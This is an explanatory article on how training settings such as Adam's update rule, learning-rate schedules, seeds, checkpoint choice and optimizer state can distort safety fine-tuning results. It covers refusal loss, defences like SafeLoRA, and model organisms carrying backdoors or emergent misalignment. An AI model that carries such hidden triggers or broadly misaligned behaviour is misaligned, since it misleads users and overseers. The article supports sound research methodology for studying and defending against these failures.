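# Optimization and Training Dynamics for Interpreting Safety Fine-Tuning Experiments

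## What a safety fine-tuning experiment measures, and how the training run can mislead

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that already works. A developer takes a chat model, such as one of Meta's Llama models, and trains it on a smaller set of examples to make it better at a particular job, like solving school maths problems or answering customers in a company's style. The makers of chat models have usually also trained them to refuse requests for help with violence, fraud or weapons. Fine-tuning can weaken those refusals, sometimes even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. Since 2023, researchers have been measuring this damage and proposing ways to prevent it.

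A safety fine-tuning experiment trains a model further to test whether an intervention, such as a dataset, an added term in the training objective or a defence, makes the model's behaviour safer or more harmful. The result also depends on how the researchers ran the training, including the size and number of weight updates, which weights could change, and the random numbers used. A training artifact is a measured effect that comes from these choices rather than from the intervention. Artifacts can be large. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kwak, Alssum and colleagues, 2025) cut unsafe responses from 16% to about 5% just by choosing better training settings.

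### One run, from chat model to score

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) describe a typical run. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on public collections of everyday instructions. One collection, Dolly, supplied 14,624 prompts, each paired with the response the model should learn to give. Training on examples that include the wanted response is called supervised fine-tuning.

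A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the wanted response. For a prompt $x$ and a response of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it is the average negative log-probability per response token:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

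Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If a response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the loss is their average, 1.39. If the model gave every token a probability of 1, the loss would be zero. The formula doesn't include safety, so any change in whether the model refuses dangerous requests is a side effect of training, and researchers have to measure it separately.

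The computer works through the pairs in batches, 64 at a time in this run. For each batch it computes the loss and then the gradient, which gives, for every trainable weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. An optimizer then moves each weight in the opposite direction. In the simplest version the update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\, g$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is the learning rate, here $2 \times 10^{-5}$. (Fraser and colleagues used a version of AdamW, which rescales the gradient before applying it.) One such update is a step, and one pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the conversion: steps per epoch equal the number of examples divided by the batch size. For Dolly that makes 229 steps, the last on a half-full batch, and about 1,145 steps over the five epochs of the run.

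Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training starts, such as the learning rate, the batch size, and which weights can change. Full fine-tuning can change all the weights. Fraser and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. The seed is the number that initializes the random number generator, which determines things such as the order of the training examples. Two runs with the same hyperparameters but different seeds end with different weights.

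During fine-tuning, researchers save checkpoints, which Google Cloud's *Use checkpoints in Gemini model tuning* defines as snapshots of the model's state at a specific point in the process. Google's service keeps several so that users can compare them and pick the best one before overfitting, when the model keeps improving on its training examples but gets worse on new ones. By default, the service uses the last checkpoint as the result. Fraser and colleagues saved one checkpoint per epoch.

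Each checkpoint then received 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a public safety test, and a second language model judged whether each reply gave substantial help. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that a model answers rather than refuses, as scored by keywords or by a judge model. The term is used even when the tester simply asks, without attempting an attack. Papers also report a "harmfulness rate" or "harmful score", but these differ in what counts as harm, so numbers from different papers are rarely comparable. The judge also makes errors, and in its developers' tests the SORRY-Bench judge reached 81% agreement with human annotators.

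### What the experiments compare

The simplest experiment fine-tunes a model and compares its harmfulness before and after. This comparison mixes the effect of the new examples' content with the effect of further training. Fraser and colleagues tried to separate these effects with a matched control, a run identical to the treated run except that a harmless equivalent replaces the intervention. For the control, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to the training questions. Harmfulness ended much lower than after training on human-written answers, and they concluded that the newness of the content caused most of the increase. The control is good but imperfect, because a model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so the loss starts low and the weights may move less. The lower harmfulness could therefore partly reflect smaller weight changes rather than more familiar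 content.

Defence studies add a method meant to preserve safety and measure how well it protects the model. SafeLoRA, published in 2024, is a widely used example. It takes the difference in weights between a safety-trained model and its predecessor without safety training, treats that difference as the directions in weight space that matter for safety, and projects the fine-tuning update onto them wherever the update strays too far. A defence can always keep a model safe by blocking learning altogether, so the comparison also needs accuracy on the task that the fine-tuning was for. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports both. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, ordinary LoRA brought Llama-3.1-8B to 68.5% accuracy with 6.9% harmful responses. The safest SafeLoRA checkpoint had 2.5% harmful responses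 but only 49.7% accuracy, while the most accurate had 3.2% and 67.8%. SafeLoRA's accuracy was therefore either nearly nineteen points below ordinary LoRA's or less than one point below, depending on which checkpoint the researchers picked.

Other researchers deliberately train a model to have a known bad property so that they can study it. Such a model is called a model organism. The property may be a backdoor, which is a behaviour trained to appear only when a particular trigger is in the prompt. It may also be emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes this behaviour as broad but uneven across test questions. After training a model organism, researchers try to repair it and measure how much of the bad behaviour remains.

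Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, used this design with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. They trained the model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At intervals they asked it eight harmless questions, sampled 50 answers to each, and had a judge model rate every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence (whether it was readable and relevant). An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. At first, repair looked almost instant, taking about 40 safe examples, and it seemed to protect the model against the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, the repaired model could become misaligned again.

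### Four ways a run produces its own result

An arm is one of the versions of a run that an experiment compares, such as "with the defence" and "without". Training artifacts take four forms:

- The arms received different amounts of training. Example: both arms train for three epochs, but one dataset is four times as large.
- The run was too short for the effect to appear. Example: researchers test a defence after one epoch, and it would have failed by the tenth.
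- The run broke the model. Example: the model now replies to everything with a single letter, and the judge scores the letter as unsafe.
- The difference is seed noise. Example: two seeds of one recipe differ by more than the two arms do.

Unequal training is easy to cause by accident, because researchers tend to hold the number of epochs fixed. Fraser and colleagues point out that, with a fixed batch size, the larger dataset then gets more steps, so nobody can tell whether content or step count made the difference. They cut their second dataset to the size of Dolly for this reason. The gap can be wide, as it is between two datasets in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments. ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, has 2,201 training examples, and BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, has 9,064. At their usual batch size of 16, five epochs take 690 steps on ARC and 2,835 on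 BoolQ.

Matching the steps does not settle the matter, since an intervention can itself stop the model from learning. The defence comparison in *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), run on Qwen-3.5-4B, has this pattern on GSM8K:

| Arm | Harmful score (lower is safer) | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model before fine-tuning | 0.350 | 0.170 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.637 ± 0.047 | 0.633 ± 0.064 |
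| Lisa (a defence) | 0.532 ± 0.032 | 0.290 ± 0.041 |
| SaLoRA (a defence) | 0.656 ± 0.016 | 0.655 ± 0.061 |
| SafeLoRA | 0.358 ± 0.012 | 0.135 |

SafeLoRA kept the model's harm score almost exactly at its starting level, but accuracy also stayed at or slightly below its starting level, so the arm had learned no maths. SaLoRA learned as much as plain fine-tuning did and was no safer. On this task, then, lower harm went with less learning, and harm scores alone cannot distinguish protection from a failure to learn. The same paper's results on SST-2, a test of whether a film review is positive or negative, are much more favourable to SafeLoRA: a harmful score of 0.363 against 0.546 for plain fine-tuning, with accuracy of 0.952 against 0.973. But the aligned model already scored 0.940 there before any fine-tuning, so accuracy on SST-2 would barely differ even if an arm had learned nothing. However,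 Vishnubhotla and colleagues found SafeLoRA checkpoints that were both safer and more accurate than plain LoRA when they fine-tuned two other Qwen models on GSM8K, so these results don't count against the method in general.

Run length matters most when the harm builds up slowly. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tracked Llama-3.1-8B through fine-tuning on a harmful dataset. ASR began at 0.015 and reached nearly 100% within 20 epochs. Four defences delayed the increase considerably, but none stopped it. If the experiment had ended early, the defences would have appeared to prevent the harm. That result would have been accurate for its checkpoint, but it could mislead a developer who plans to train for a long time.

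A safety classifier can mistake a model that has lost the ability to write normal replies for a harmful one. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3-4B on ARC, where every correct response is a single letter. Accuracy on the task rose from 78% to 87%, and the harmfulness rate rose from 27% to 49%. When they read the replies to the safety questions, they found that many had collapsed into single characters. Llama Guard, the classifier used as the judge, labelled many of these as unsafe. Replying "C" to a request for help with a crime gives no help, so much of the apparent harm came from using a judge that couldn't sensibly score such replies. Another judge could make the opposite error and rate a model as cautious when it has only lost the ability to write sentences.

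Fraser and colleagues repeated every fine-tuning run with five seeds. In their most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four epochs on Dolly, harmfulness was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. The data and hyperparameters were held constant, so this difference of about 40 of the 440 test requests is seed noise. If the two numbers had come from single runs of an undefended and a defended arm, the defense could have appeared to have an effect.

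### Two opposite errors

These artifacts can lead researchers to credit an intervention with an effect that the training caused. For example, a defence may appear to protect a model only because the model in that arm barely learned, or a repair may work only because the repair data happened to be longer. Researchers can also miss a real effect of the intervention because the run was badly tuned.

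Missed effects get less attention, partly because a null result seldom becomes a paper, but they do appear in the baselines of other papers. *AsFT* (2025) reports that two rivals to its own defence work well only within a narrow range of learning rates, and that harm rises quickly outside it. If so, a study that tested either rival at a single learning rate could easily have found it ineffective. The claim deserves some caution because it comes from a competitor, and it also illustrates how effects get missed, since researchers usually have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) handles this better than most. Its main results compare a defence trained with LoRA against a baseline trained with full fine-tuning, but its appendix tests both methods with both kinds of training, so readers can check whether that difference drove the result.

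The final results of a fine-tuning experiment sometimes fit more than one explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares a model trained on insecure code with controls trained on similar code that has an educational purpose. After 180 steps, the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time, with an interval from 0.3% to 11.8%. Three control runs with different seeds gave 4.5%, 6.3% and 7.3%. The insecure-code rate is below all three control rates, and the intervals overlap almost entirely. These final rates can't show whether insecure code has no effect on this model or whether 180 steps at these settings were too few to bring the effect out.

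Different training histories can produce the same final score. A low ASR at the end of a defended run may mean that the defence worked, but it could also occur because the weights hardly moved, the harm had yet to appear, the judge scored nonsense as refusal, or the seed was lucky. Distinguishing these explanations requires other measurements: task accuracy shows whether the model learned the task, a coherence score shows whether it still writes intelligible text, repeated seeds show how much the score varies by chance, and earlier checkpoints show whether the score was rising or falling. The direction of change varies unpredictably between studies. Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness rose or stayed level over the epochs. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, using other models, datasets and a different judge, found that safety generally got worse in the first two epochs and then improved.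 Both of their 8-billion-parameter models were about as harmful at the last checkpoint as before fine-tuning, so an evaluation of only that checkpoint, after five epochs, would have found almost none of the damage present after two.

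## How Adam turns gradients into weight changes

The usual optimizer for fine-tuning language models is AdamW, a variant of *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014). In plain gradient descent, a gradient ten times as large gives a step ten times as large. Adam instead divides each gradient by its own recent size, so the length of a step depends mostly on the learning rate and on whether successive gradients point the same way. The loss and gradient size recorded in the usual training logs are therefore a poor guide to how much a model has changed.

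### The update rule

For every weight, Adam keeps two running averages, $m$ for the gradient and $v$ for the squared gradient. At step $t$, with gradient $g_t$, it updates them:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly old gradients fade. Their defaults are 0.9 and 0.999, so $m$ mostly reflects the last ten or so steps and $v$ roughly the last thousand. Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small early on. After one step, $m$ is only a tenth of the gradient and $v$ a thousandth of its square. Bias correction divides out the shortfall:

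$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t} \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

Here $\beta_1^t$ means $\beta_1$ to the power $t$, so the correction fades as training goes on. The weight $\theta$ then moves:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

The learning rate is $\eta$, and $\epsilon$ is a constant, $10^{-8}$ by default, that prevents division by zero. Since $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ is the typical size of recent gradients, the fraction usually lies between $-1$ and $1$, so a weight moves by at most about $\eta$ per step. But Kingma and Ba note that if a weight's gradient has been zero for a long time and then becomes nonzero, the step can reach $(1-\beta_1)/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$ times the learning rate, which is 3.16 with the defaults.

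The table follows one weight that starts at 0.05, with a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and gradients of 0.2, 0.1 and $-0.1$.

| Step | Gradient | $\hat m$ | $\sqrt{\hat v}$ | Fraction | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 1.00 | 0.049980 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.147 | 0.158 | 0.93 | 0.049961 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.056 | 0.141 | 0.40 | 0.049953 |

At step 2, for instance, $m$ is $0.9\times0.02+0.1\times0.1=0.028$, and dividing by $1-0.9^2=0.19$ gives 0.147. At step 1 the fraction is exactly 1 because the corrected averages contain only one gradient. So every weight in the model moves by the full learning rate on that step, whether its gradient is 0.2 or 0.00002. At step 3 the gradient has changed sign, but the weight keeps falling because the average is still positive.

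AdamW also shrinks each weight a little at every step, which is known as weight decay. In the form most libraries use, it subtracts a further $\eta\lambda\theta_{t-1}$, where $\lambda$ is often 0.01. Older implementations added $\lambda\theta$ to the gradient instead. For plain gradient descent the two are equivalent, but Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that they differ under Adam, because the added term then passes through the division by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ and weights with large gradients shrink less than the others. Taking the decay out of the division improved test error on image classification by 15% in relative terms. In a short fine-tuning run the decay does very little to the original weights. At a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ it removes 0.00002% of a weight per step, or about 0.02% over 1,145 steps. (With LoRA it shrinks the trained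 correction instead, which pulls the model back towards where it started.)

### Multiplying the loss, and reweighting its parts

If a researcher multiplies the whole loss by ten, every gradient grows tenfold. Then $\hat m$ grows tenfold, $\hat v$ grows a hundredfold, and its square root grows tenfold, so the factors cancel in Adam's update. Only $\epsilon$ keeps the cancellation from being exact, and it matters only for weights whose gradients are about as small as $\epsilon$. With plain gradient descent, the same change would be equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by ten.

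The cancellation doesn't extend to the parts of a loss. Many defences add a safety term to the task loss, so that the model trains on $L_{\text{task}} + c\,L_{\text{safety}}$. Take a weight whose task gradient is 0.3 and whose safety gradient is $-0.1$:

| Loss | Combined gradient | First Adam step |
|---|---|---|
| Task + safety | 0.2 | down by $\eta$ |
| 10 × (task + safety) | 2.0 | down by $\eta$ |
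| Task + 3 × safety | 0 | none |
| Task + 10 × safety | −0.7 | up by $\eta$ |

Under Adam, the coefficient $c$ can change the direction of a weight's first step but can't make it longer. With a large $c$, the safety term therefore uses up steps that would otherwise have served the task, instead of adding protection on top of normal learning. This is one way a defended arm can end up both safe and untrained.

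The same reasoning applies to whether the code sums or averages the loss over a response's tokens, which papers rarely report. Compared with averaging, summing multiplies each response's gradient by its length. Adam would cancel this factor if all responses were equally long, but when lengths vary, summing gives long responses more influence on the direction of training than short ones.

### Small steady gradients and large erratic ones

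Kingma and Ba call the fraction $\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v}$ a signal-to-noise ratio. It is close to 1 or $-1$ when recent gradients are consistent and close to 0 when they cancel out. A weight whose gradient is 0.001 at every step has a ratio of 1 and moves by the full learning rate each time, so after 1,000 steps at $2\times10^{-5}$ it has moved 0.02. A weight whose gradient alternates between 1 and $-1$ ends about where it began, although its gradients are a thousand times larger.

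Most real weights fall in between. A weight whose gradients are random with an average of zero still drifts, but slowly. After 1,000 steps it will typically have moved about 32 times the learning rate, compared with 1,000 times for a weight whose gradients always agree.

Weights can therefore keep moving after the loss has almost stopped falling. For a small step, the loss falls by roughly the gradient times the distance moved. If every gradient shrinks to a hundredth of its size and keeps its sign, Adam's steps will eventually be as long as before, but each will lower the loss by only about a hundredth as much. This can happen when a model has nearly memorized its training examples, because the loss still falls slightly as the model becomes more confident in them.

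The effect has a lag, which matters in short runs. Because $v$ averages over about a thousand steps, large gradients from the start of training stay in the denominator for a long time. Suppose a weight's gradient is 1 for the first 100 steps and 0.1 after that. At step 1,000, Adam moves the weight by 38% of the learning rate. Plain gradient descent would have cut its step to 10% of the original length as soon as the gradient dropped. If the gradient had dropped to 0.01 instead, Adam's step at step 1,000 would be only 4% of the learning rate, and it would take several thousand more steps to recover. So Adam's steps often shrink near the end of a run, but much less than the gradients do.

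### Loss values, gradient norms and clipping

Training software usually logs the loss and the gradient norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared gradients. Neither measures how far the weights have moved. With Adam, two runs whose gradient norms differ by a constant factor of 100 can make the same updates. The distance between the starting and final weights measures movement directly, though a large distance need not mean a large change in behaviour.

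This distinction matters for the control by Fraser and colleagues, in which a model trained on its own answers instead of human-written ones. Its low starting loss isn't by itself a reason for the weights to move less under Adam. A better reason is that, if the answers are random samples from the model's own probabilities, the average gradient at the start is exactly zero, because the model already matches the distribution it is learning from. The gradients from individual batches are then only noise, so Adam takes small steps in inconsistent directions. Measuring how far the weights move in both arms would show how much of the difference in harm is accompanied by a difference in movement.

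Gradient clipping is another setting that can have little effect on how far Adam moves the weights. It scales down any gradient whose norm exceeds a threshold, often 1. If the norm is 10 at every step, clipping at 1 divides every gradient by ten, and Adam cancels the division just as it cancels a change in the loss scale. Lowering the threshold to make training gentler may therefore leave the weights moving about as far as before.

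Gradient clipping guards against outliers when it catches some batches and not others. Suppose a weight has had steady gradients and one bad batch produces a gradient fifty times the usual size. Without clipping, that step is about three times as long as normal. The bad batch also raises $v$, so after its effect on $m$ fades, the next several hundred steps are little more than half the normal length. Clipping prevents most of this, but total movement has to be limited through the learning rate, the number of steps or an explicit penalty on distance.

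### How missing bias correction passed for forgetting

Researchers have already mistaken an optimizer fault for a property of models and data. BERT is a Google language model used mostly to classify text. By 2020 several groups had reported that fine-tuning its large version on small datasets was unreliable. Of two runs that differed only in their random seed, one might produce a good classifier and the other might do no better than guessing. The two main explanations were catastrophic forgetting, in which later training overwrites what a model learned earlier, and the small size of the datasets. Researchers built remedies on these explanations, such as Mixout, which randomly resets weights to their pre-trained values during training to keep the model from drifting too far.

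Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, tested both explanations. To test forgetting, they took three failed and three successful runs on RTE, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, and put the original weights back into the fine-tuned models, starting from the top layer. The failed models had become worse at BERT's original task of filling in missing words, and restoring about 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to fix this. But the training loss in the failed runs had stayed near 0.69, the loss of a model that gives each of two answers a probability of one half. These models had never learned the new task, so learning it couldn't have made them forget the old one. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that failed optimization caused the forgetting.

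To test the effect of dataset size, they cut three larger datasets to 1,000 examples each and trained with 25 seeds on each. With the usual three epochs, many more runs failed. When they trained on the small datasets for as many steps as on the full ones, only one run failed across all three. The smaller datasets had looked unstable because a fixed number of epochs gave them fewer steps. Having fewer examples still lowered the final scores.

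In the failed runs, gradients in the lower layers became vanishingly small early in training and stayed that way, partly because BERT's original recipe used a version of Adam without bias correction. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, traced how this omission spread from Google's implementation into Hugging Face's Transformers and several other popular libraries.

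The size of the fault is easy to compute. With a constant gradient $g$, the uncorrected averages are $m_t = (1-\beta_1^t)\,g$ and $v_t = (1-\beta_2^t)\,g^2$, so the update is the learning rate times

$$\frac{1-\beta_1^t}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}$$

With $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$, Adam's update without bias correction is $0.1/\sqrt{0.001}=3.16$ times the corrected update at step 1 and $0.651/0.0998=6.5$ times at step 10. The ratio peaks at about 6.6 around step 12 and is still 1.26 at step 1,000. It doesn't depend on the gradients, as long as $\epsilon$ is negligible.

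The recipe included a warm-up, a gradual rise of the learning rate from zero, which one might expect to hide the problem. It didn't. In the setup that Mosbach and colleagues used for RTE, three epochs come to 468 steps. The learning rate rises to $2\times10^{-5}$ over the first 47 and then falls linearly to zero:

| Step | Scheduled learning rate | Excess factor | Effective learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
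| 1 | $0.04\times10^{-5}$ | 3.16 | $0.1\times10^{-5}$ |
| 10 | $0.4\times10^{-5}$ | 6.5 | $2.8\times10^{-5}$ |
| 47 | $2.0\times10^{-5}$ | 4.6 | $9.3\times10^{-5}$ |
| 100 | $1.7\times10^{-5}$ | 3.2 | $5.7\times10^{-5}$ |
| 300 | $0.8\times10^{-5}$ | 2.0 | $1.6\times10^{-5}$ |

The model trained at up to nearly five times the learning rate the researchers intended. The recipe included gradient clipping, but this couldn't prevent the problem because the excess arises after the gradient is clipped. On large datasets, most of the training happens after the ratio of actual to intended learning rate has fallen close to 1, which explains why the fault did no visible harm there.

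Zhang and colleagues ran BERT with and without the correction to isolate its effect, using 50 seeds for each of four datasets. Without it, 48% of the runs on RTE scored below 55%, close to random guessing. With it, the scores varied much less. The recipe Mosbach and colleagues recommended both adds the correction and extends training from 3 to 20 epochs. It raised average accuracy on RTE from 50.9%, slightly worse than always giving the more common answer, to 67.3%. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, it cut the standard deviation across seeds from 25.6 points to 1.8. In further tests on RTE, each change helped on its own, and the two together worked best. Both teams found that longer training can make up for the missing correction, so part of the problem was that three epochs were often too few.

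When Zhang and colleagues used the corrected optimizer to retest the remedies built on the old explanations, most of the benefits shrank. For example, a penalty that pulls weights back towards their pre-trained values reached 69.6% on RTE, against 69.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers suggested that such methods had been easing the difficulty that the faulty optimizer created. But training first on a larger related dataset still raised average scores.

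Some safety defences similarly hold a fine-tuned model near its starting weights, and the papers proposing them attribute the result to preserved safety. If the undefended baseline trains with steps that are too long, for whatever reason, such a defence can score well by correcting that mistake. The BERT case also shows that a fault can persist long after it is described. In 2014, Kingma and Ba tested Adam without bias correction and reported instability in the first epochs when $\beta_2$ was close to 1.

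### Carrying optimizer state from one stage to the next

The running averages and the step count make up the optimizer's state. When an experiment trains a model in two stages, such as a harmful stage followed by a repair, the researcher either keeps this state or starts the second stage with a new optimizer. A researcher who saves and reloads only the weights discards the state, and can easily do so without noticing.

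The choice changes the early steps. Suppose that in the second stage a weight gets a constant gradient of 0.1. The table gives the step length as a multiple of the learning rate, assuming a long first stage that ended with gradients averaging zero:

| State at the start of stage two | Step 1 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|
| New optimizer | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Kept, typical first-stage gradient 0.001 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
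| Kept, typical first-stage gradient 1 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

In the middle row, the old $v$ is negligible and the bias correction has already faded, so the overshoot is almost the same as in the BERT case. This could happen when a model has thoroughly learned its first dataset and is then trained on very different examples. In the bottom row, the old $v$ is so large that the new data barely change the weights for the first ten steps. If the first stage's gradients had not averaged zero, the old $m$ would also push the weights in the first stage's direction for another ten or twenty steps.

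These differences affect claims about how fast a behaviour appears or disappears, such as the quick repair that Rao and colleagues saw at first. In a multi-stage design like theirs, the speed measured over the first few steps depends on whether the optimizer's state carried over from the previous stage. Two papers using the same data and learning rate could report different repair times just because one kept that state and the other reset it.

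### Other optimizers, and different solutions at equal loss

Adam handles each weight separately, but the gradients of weights in a layer's matrix tend to rise and fall together. SOAP (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) accounts for these relationships by rotating the gradient matrix into coordinates derived from an older optimizer, Shampoo, running Adam there, and rotating the result back. If two weights nearly always receive the same gradient, the rotated coordinates can separate their sum from their difference, so a small but steady difference gets its own full-length step. SOAP adds only one hyperparameter, which sets how often it recomputes the rotation. *Understanding SOAP from the Perspective of Gradient Whitening* (2025) treats Adam, Shampoo and SOAP as different approximations of one ideal rescaling.

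Muon goes further. It averages the gradient as Adam does and then splits the resulting matrix into separate patterns, each with a strength (its singular value). It sets all the strengths to 1:

$$m_t = U\Sigma V^\top \quad\longrightarrow\quad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,UV^\top$$

$\Sigma$ holds the strengths, and $U$ and $V$ hold the patterns. If one pattern has strength 10 and another 0.1, plain gradient descent learns the first a hundred times faster, while Muon moves equally far along both. Scaling the loss does not change Muon's update either. When gradients are inconsistent, their average is small and Adam's steps shrink, but Muon scales the average back up and takes a full-size step. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) finds that this makes Muon prone to overshoot near a solution and suggests switching to AdamW late in training. The same learning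 rate therefore means different things for Muon and AdamW, so using one value for both is not a matched comparison.

These optimizers are mostly used for pre-training. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon and argues that Muon can generalize worse because it lacks gradient descent's tendency to learn simple patterns first. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead found that small language models pre-trained with Muon coped better with corrupted text and adapted better to new tasks than those pre-trained with Adam on the same budget. The models' losses weren't equal, so the experiments can't show whether Muon found a different kind of solution or just trained the models better. However, Ruan and colleagues proved that, for a simplified one-layer classifier, Muon separates the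 classes by a wider margin than Adam at any given training loss.

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the optimizer helps determine which solution a network reaches, as well as how quickly. They trained small networks in sequence on three versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, each with the pixels rearranged differently. They tuned plain gradient descent, AdamW and Shampoo separately, and for each of ten seeds they started all three from identical weights. Shampoo scored best on average across the three tasks, mostly because it forgot less. In a second test, a network learned the digits two at a time. With Adam it ended up accurate only on the last pair, and a lower learning rate didn't help. With Shampoo it kept some accuracy on the earlier pairs.

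If this holds for large language models, an experiment that measures how much safety training survives fine-tuning also partly measures the effect of the optimizer. The evidence is thin because the networks are tiny and the tasks are artificial, and Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments. Mosbach and colleagues offer firmer evidence that models with equal loss can behave differently, even when trained with the same optimizer. Among 450 BERT models trained on RTE with different seeds and settings, those with the same training loss differed noticeably in accuracy on new examples.

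*Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a large recent study, found evidence to the contrary. It trained language models with six optimizers, including Adam, Muon and SOAP, from the same starting weights and on the same data, then compared their losses on held-out text. After 2,000 steps, the six models had high losses on the same passages and low losses on the same passages. The gap in loss between any two models was nearly constant across the text, even though their weights were very different. Changing the source of the training data altered the pattern much more than changing the optimizer did.

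Neither this study nor the digit experiments measured refusals, so the size of the optimizer's effect on safety results remains open. A strictly constant gap would mean that two models with equal average loss also have nearly equal loss on each kind of passage, which would leave little room for hidden differences between optimizers. But the study covers pre-training from scratch and compares losses averaged over batches of ordinary web text. Harmful requests are rare in such text, and whether a model refuses one can depend on the first few tokens of its reply, so the average could hide a difference in refusals. Fine-tuning also differs from pre-training because it starts from a model that already has safety training to lose. If the arms of a comparison use different optimizers, the optimizer is therefore a second possible explanation for any difference between them.

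## Learning rate, schedule, batch size and number of steps

Adam changes each weight by about the learning rate at each step, whatever the size of the gradients. A researcher who knows the number of steps and the learning rate at each one can therefore estimate, before training, how far a run could move the weights. Dataset size, batch size and the number of epochs matter because together they determine the number of steps.

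In 2023 researchers reported that fine-tuning chat models on ordinary, harmless instructions makes them answer more harmful requests. A later group replied that poorly chosen values for these settings cause most of this damage. Both sides have compared runs that could move the weights by very different amounts.

### How far a run can move the weights

Let $\eta_t$ be the learning rate at step $t$ of a run with $T$ steps. Each step moves a weight by at most about $\eta_t$, so the whole run moves it by at most about the sum:

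$$|\theta_T - \theta_0| \lesssim \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t$$

The limit is approximate because Adam occasionally takes a longer step and weight decay adds a little movement. A weight reaches it only if its gradients always have the same sign. If the gradients are random with an average of zero, the typical distance is the square root of the sum of the squared learning rates.

For example, a run of 1,000 steps might raise the learning rate linearly from zero to a peak of $10^{-4}$ over the first 100 steps. The rate averages half the peak during those steps, so they contribute 0.005 to the sum of the learning rates over all steps. If the rate then stays at the peak, the other 900 steps contribute 0.09, for a total of 0.095. If it instead falls linearly to zero, they contribute 0.045, for a total of 0.05.

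| Schedule | Limit (consistent gradients) | Typical distance (random gradients) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.100 | 0.0032 |
| Warm-up, then constant | 0.095 | 0.0031 |
| Warm-up, then linear decay | 0.050 | 0.0018 |
| Warm-up, then cosine decay | 0.050 | 0.0019 |

Two papers could therefore report the same optimizer, peak learning rate and number of steps even if one run's limit is nearly twice the other's.

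Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps leaves the limit unchanged but cuts the random distance by about 29%. In principle, a longer run at a lower learning rate can therefore learn whatever is consistent across the examples while the rest of the model drifts less. This is the best theoretical reason to expect that better settings could preserve safety without hurting task performance. It assumes that refusals disappear through random drift. If the examples consistently push the model towards complying with requests, the longer run will lose refusals too.

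### Warm-up and decay

Warm-up keeps Adam's first steps small because Adam's running averages are then based on so few batches that noise strongly affects the direction of each step.

After warm-up, most schedules lower the rate so that the weights can settle. Cosine decay follows half a cosine wave:

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\max}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\cos(\pi p)\right)$$

Here $p$ is the fraction of the decay phase that has passed. The cosine rate is 85% of its peak a quarter of the way through and 15% three quarters of the way through, compared with 75% and 25% under linear decay. Both schedules average half the peak rate, so they have the same limit on total movement during the phase. By the midpoint, however, the cosine schedule has used 82% of that limit and the linear one 75%, so late checkpoints from a cosine run will tend to resemble each other more than those from a linear run.

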